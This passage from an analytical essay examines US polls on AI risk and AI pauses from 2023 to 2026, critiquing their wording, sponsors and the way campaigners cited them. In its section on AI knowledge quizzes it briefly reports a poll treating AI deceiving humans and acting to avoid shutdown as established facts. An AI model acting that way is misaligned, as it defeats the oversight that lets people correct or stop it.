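The percentages are rough, because the sample was small and Rethink Priorities did not weight it. They also depend on which reasons came to people's minds. In March, Public First had asked a similar question of people who put the risk of extinction below 1 in 100, but it gave them a list of reasons to tick. Of these, 39% ticked "This sounds like something from science fiction", a reason that only 2.9% of Rethink Priorities' respondents wrote down unprompted. The groups are not the same, but a gap that large suggests that many people will accept a reason for their opinion when a pollster offers one. The most common reason was similar in both groups. Among Public First's sceptics, 53% thought something else, such as climate change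 or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy civilisation.

Rethink Priorities did not sort the comments of people who agreed, and said that many of those comments only repeated that AI was a risk. There is therefore no comparable account of why the majority agreed.

### AIPI and the 72% who wanted AI slowed

Daniel Colson launched the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in August 2023 with the results of the July poll. Its press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, describes AIPI's core mission as demonstrating "that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". It also says that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that AIPI wanted to pressure lawmakers to act. These aims give AIPI an interest in how its polls turn out, although YouGov did the interviewing. The release does acknowledge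 that AI was less salient than other political issues.

The launch release led with the finding that 72% of voters preferred to slow down the development of AI, "compared to just 8%" who preferred to speed it up. The two numbers come from different questions. According to AI Impacts, 72% chose the statement that "we should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and 12% chose the opposite one. The 8% comes from a question asked after brief arguments, in which 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately". The AI Policy Institute's home page correctly pairs 82% with 8%, but *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, an article about a different poll, repeats the mismatched pair.

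AIPI asked the same 1,001 voters about slowing or stopping AI in at least four ways, and the answers varied a great deal.

| AIPI's question, July 2023 | In favour of caution | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly and deliberately, or speed up (after brief arguments) | 82% | 8% |
| Slow down development and deployment, or develop and deploy more quickly | 72% | 12% |
| It would be a good thing if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly | 62% | 26% |
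| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

Fewer voters supported a legally enforced pause than favoured going "slowly and deliberately". At least 23% wanted AI to slow down but did not support such a pause, and twice as many people opposed the pause as wanted to speed AI up. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published the pause result in a later release, describing it as "about half" in favour and one-quarter against. Milder rules had more support. For instance, 65% wanted companies to show that advanced models were safe before releasing them, and 11% were opposed, though AIPI had again presented brief arguments first.

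The question that produced the 72% figure also didn't let voters say that the current pace was fine. When Public First included that choice in March, only 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. In the AIMS survey, also from 2023, 49% thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought its pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. In all of these polls, people who wanted slower progress far outnumbered those who wanted faster progress, but they were a majority only when the pollster offered no middle option.

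AIPI's launch release also says that 86% of voters "believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event". That total combines the 28% who called such an event extremely likely, the 25% who called it very likely and the 33% who called it somewhat likely. Without the "somewhat" answers, it is 53%. The release's subheading and AIPI's home page give the total as 83%, but the three answers add up to 86%.

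The release also says that 76% of voters believe AI could one day threaten humanity's survival. According to AI Impacts, AIPI asked voters how concerned they were about such a threat, rather than whether they believed in it, and 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. Without the "somewhat concerned" group, the total is 43%. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* kept close to the release's wording, while the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported that 76% had "expressed worry", which is closer to what AIPI asked.

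Pollsters commonly count "somewhat" answers, and the 55% who agreed with the CAIS statement in YouGov's poll include 30% who agreed only somewhat. The practice is more of a problem with AIPI's scales. For these questions, AI Impacts lists three degrees of concern or likelihood but only one answer on the other side, "not at all". A voter who thought an AI catastrophe was possible but unlikely would have had to choose between "somewhat likely" and "not at all likely", and AIPI counted "somewhat likely" as belief.

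The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* (2023) reports a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters conducted on 2–6 September. Another AI Policy Institute poll, on 13 December, reached 1,222 voters and had a reported margin of error of 4.2 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.8 points, so the weighting was probably heavy.

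## How campaigners and critics used the polls, 2023 to 2026

Campaigners cited the polls to show that the public supported the signatories, and critics replied that the results showed much less. They were often arguing about different things, because "representative" can have at least three meanings. It can mean that the signatories represent AI experts, that the respondents represent the public, or that the poll question reflects what the letter asked for.

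Only a survey of AI researchers, not a poll of the public, can show whether Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton speak for their field. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question on the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered it gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. Many people would consider a 5% chance of extinction a global priority, but the figure doesn't show how many researchers would sign the CAIS statement, let alone the pause letter.

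In September 2023, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios for *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* that the pause letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with AI developers, whatever public attention they had won. Because his complaint was about the letter's standing with experts, majority support among the public could not answer it.

### What campaigners claimed

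Ipsos interviewed 4,415 adults online for Reuters on 9–15 May 2023, between the pause letter and the CAIS statement. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* reported that 61% agreed that AI posed a risk to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Landon Klein, FLI's director of US policy, compared the moment to the start of the nuclear era and said campaigners had "the benefit of public perception that is consistent with the need to take action".

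Klein worded this carefully, but Reuters reported no question about a pause. Agreeing that AI is risky is closer to agreeing with the CAIS statement than to supporting a pause, but the match is still loose. In the Reuters poll, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters saw a threat to humankind. When YouGov asked about the CAIS statement three weeks later, Biden voters were more likely than Trump voters to agree with it. Some Trump voters may have seen a threat but disliked the idea of a "global priority".

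The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) cited polls as evidence of public concern about catastrophe and of a "preference for a slowdown". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had signed the letter, said he had supported it to make experts' fears known, and that the public were "very, very concerned, as confirmed by multiple subsequent surveys". The institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, said that 80% of Americans didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. The release gave no figure for support for a pause, although several pollsters had measured it by then.

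AIPI had launched the month before with the open aim of using polls to press lawmakers. In July 2024, the Future of Life Institute (2024) likewise presented a poll as evidence that voters, including tech workers, were united behind SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

In October 2025, FLI published a statement alongside a poll it had conducted. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". In the release, which FLI later reposted as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), Aguirre said that nobody building such AI had asked the public whether it approved, but that FLI had asked and people "think it's unacceptable".

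The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for FLI from 29 September to 5 October, by text message and through an online panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the respondents as randomly selected but doesn't name the panel. The poll's 2.2-point margin of error doesn't account for weighting.

Before giving an overall view, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" and rated reasons for and against developing it. The description mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Respondents then gave their overall view, and 64% chose one of the two most cautious answers. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought superhuman AI should never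 be developed, and 34% thought it should be developed only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. (The article discloses that FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Fortune (2025) reported that 64% in the same poll thought superintelligence should wait until it is provably safe, but that figure includes the 30% who thought it should never be developed.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, went further, saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" and that experts wanted it banned. The 95% is everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible. Besides the 64%, it includes 16% whose position Bryson Gillette called ambiguous, about 11% who were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes, and the remaining 4%. FLI also described the 5% as the only supporters of the "status quo". But "normal business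 processes" also fairly describes the status quo, and counting those people would raise support for it to 16%.

The poll can't support the second half of Tegmark's sentence, which is about experts. The signatures show that some very eminent experts want a prohibition, but in Bryson Gillette's results, 52% of respondents with jobs in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group the firm listed. This is weak evidence against his claim, since there can't have been many such respondents among 2,000 adults, and working in AI is not the same as researching it.

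### Are the opinions real?

Most of the detailed criticism of these polls comes from people who take AI risk seriously. Rethink Priorities warned that its own questions might be eliciting pseudo-opinions. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) referred to the public's true attitudes on extinction "insofar as they exist". People more sceptical of the risk mostly did not criticise the polls' methods. When Reuters asked for reactions to the 61% figure, Sebastian Thrun, founder of the research lab Google X, called the concerns "very legitimate" but said the discussion was missing the reasons for building AI at all. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, said Americans might not realise how much AI they already used.

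Stoica's remark implies that better-informed people would worry less. Bryson Gillette's poll can be used to check this because it included a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% chose one of the cautious answers on superhuman AI, compared with 64% of middle scorers and 49% of low scorers. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), accordingly reports that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards.

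The quiz partly measured exposure to the campaigners' case. Two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive humans and can already act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who had been following the warnings about AI would do well on those questions. When people rated their own knowledge, the pattern reversed. Of those who favoured developing superhuman AI, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge, while 55% of the cautious group said they had only basic knowledge or none. Neither measure is good enough to show whether knowledge makes people more or less cautious.

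Another way to deal with pseudo-opinions is to have respondents weigh arguments for and against a proposal before they answer. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults this way in July and August 2025. Its director, Steven Kull, concluded that the public was wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". So people remained cautious about AI after some reflection, although Kull was describing support for regulation, not for a pause.

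### Low salience

People can hold a sincere opinion about something they rarely think about. According to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of Americans in Gallup's 2023 polling named AI as the country's most important problem. Reuters made a similar point about its own poll, noting that 82% were worried about a recession and 77% wanted more police funding. But those were separate questions, and the sizes of the majorities don't show which issue matters more to people.

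Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. They also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter and the CAIS statement. Trippenbach and his colleagues want stronger regulation and say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they complain that the warnings haven't moved anyone else.

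Campaigners can reply that low salience doesn't make an opinion false, and that salience can change. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, though a voter can expect that without caring much about AI. There was firmer evidence by the autumn, when data centres had become prominent in major midterm races, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Their article covered a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. About 8 in 10 adults in that poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. However, respondents were rating only goals for AI policy, so the result doesn't show how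 AI compares with prices or crime.

About as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers. In June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. If AI is starting to matter more to the public, jobs are probably a large part of the reason. Concern about jobs supports the pause letter, which mentioned lost jobs, more than the CAIS statement, which mentioned only extinction.

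### Sponsors with an agenda

AI Impacts pointed out in 2023 that AIPI was an advocacy organisation and that Public First, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities might have agendas too. A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything by choosing the questions, the answer options and the number in the headline, as Tegmark did with his 95%.

The best check is polling by organizations without a stake in AI policy. Several of them asked in 2026 whether AI was advancing too fast, and all of them let people answer that the pace was about right. The 2023 question that produced AIPI's 72% lacked that option. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from YouGov (2026), which polls for the Economist, and from the AP-NORC poll.

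| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | not reported | 2% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Pew and AP-NORC both use panels recruited by random sampling, so the majority doesn't depend on opt-in volunteers either. Concern about the pace of AI also looks more common than in 2023, when 49% in the AIMS survey thought AI development was too fast and only 33% in Public First's wanted to slow it down. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly.

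The type of sample still seems to affect results for smaller groups. AIPI used an opt-in panel and called age the widest split in its survey, with 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, the gap was much smaller, with 55% of those under 30 and 59% of the oldest group more concerned than excited. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60. AIPI asked only likely voters and worded its question differently, which may explain part of the difference. But Pew had found the largest errors in opt-in samples among young adults, which is a reason for some doubt about AIPI's age gap.

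Nonpartisan polls on the pace of AI can't confirm the results of sponsors' polls on particular policies. AIPI found that 82% of voters agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they controlled it. FLI's poll had found 64% support for nearly the same idea, 18 points lower, although both organisations want limits on AI. AIPI asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, which encourages agreement, while FLI's pollster offered a range of positions.

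### What happens when the pollster names an alternative

In 2023, most pollsters asked whether people supported or opposed a pause without describing the alternative. In June 2026, AIPI instead had voters choose between two policies at a time.

| AIPI's choice, June 2026 | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
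| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. It resembled the pause letter's proposal, but would have ended when a condition was met rather than after six months. Support was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, which is within the range of the April 2023 results, and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. AIPI concluded that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The same may well have been true in 2023, when people who wanted something done about AI had only the pause to support. AIPI saw a similar pattern with local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre subject to AI rules.

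This is the most damaging result for anyone who cites the 2023 polls as support for the pause letter specifically. It is less damaging to the letter itself, which called for a pause so that labs could write safety protocols, and also for new regulators. AIPI made voters choose between measures that FLI had wanted together, and the 66% who preferred standards presumably include many who would accept a pause on the way to them. The result also suits AIPI, whose report presents required standards as the sensible middle course. AIPI described those standards attractively, as guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control.

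CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on an unsponsored September 2026 poll, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Mentioning a drawback has affected answers less than mentioning an alternative. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters drawn at random from a national voter file to choose between taking care and moving fast to stay ahead of China, and about eight in ten chose care. President Trump has given competition with China as a reason not to slow down, but slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to compete with countries like China. However, a slower national industry is easy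 to accept because few people expect to be worse off themselves. Data for Progress found a narrower margin in 2023 when it presented a message for each side, with 56% agreeing with the one for slowing AI and 35% with the one against.

### The 2023 questions, asked again

The polling company Verasight ran the closest recent repeat of the pause question, surveying 1,509 adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% favoured temporarily halting work on AI that would be better than people at most tasks, to give regulation time to catch up, while 16% were opposed and 17% weren't sure. Among people who took a side, 81% were in favour, near the top of the April 2023 range of 67% to 84%.

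Verasight's question differs from the letter in ways that probably raised support. It described a system that outperforms humans at most tasks, which sounds more alarming than one "more powerful than GPT-4", and the phrase "until stronger regulations are in place" gave the pause a purpose. The question also attributed the idea to "some experts" and included no argument against it. Support for a pause has held up and may have grown, but the change in wording makes it impossible to say by how much.

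In March 2026, a survey put the CAIS sentence, word for word, to 89 people at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk 93% agreed with it, and afterwards 96% did. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote the survey with Kestin and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who come to such an event are not typical, but they suggest that the gap between their audience and the 70% in AIPI's 2023 poll is consistent with growing public concern. The gap is also consistent with no change in public opinion. They mention that only about 40% agreed when Harvard's student association put the same sentence to 273 undergraduates in 2024, which shows how much the result depends on who is asked.

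National polls show little sign that fear of extinction grew along with unease about the pace of AI. The share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race had already fallen by late 2024 and was still only 37% in March 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. In April 2025, 56% worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to a poll by political scientists described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Reuters and Ipsos found 61% on a similar question two years earlier. On Pew's broader measure, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year of both letters but also ChatGPT's first full year. It has barely moved since, and was 52% again in June 2026.

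In its poll of 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov also asked about a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Since 65% of the same respondents said AI was advancing too quickly, at least 43% of respondents thought so without agreeing with Yudkowsky. YouGov took the answers to mean that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. The answers don't show this, because a person can reject Yudkowsky's claim of certain death and still agree with the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority.
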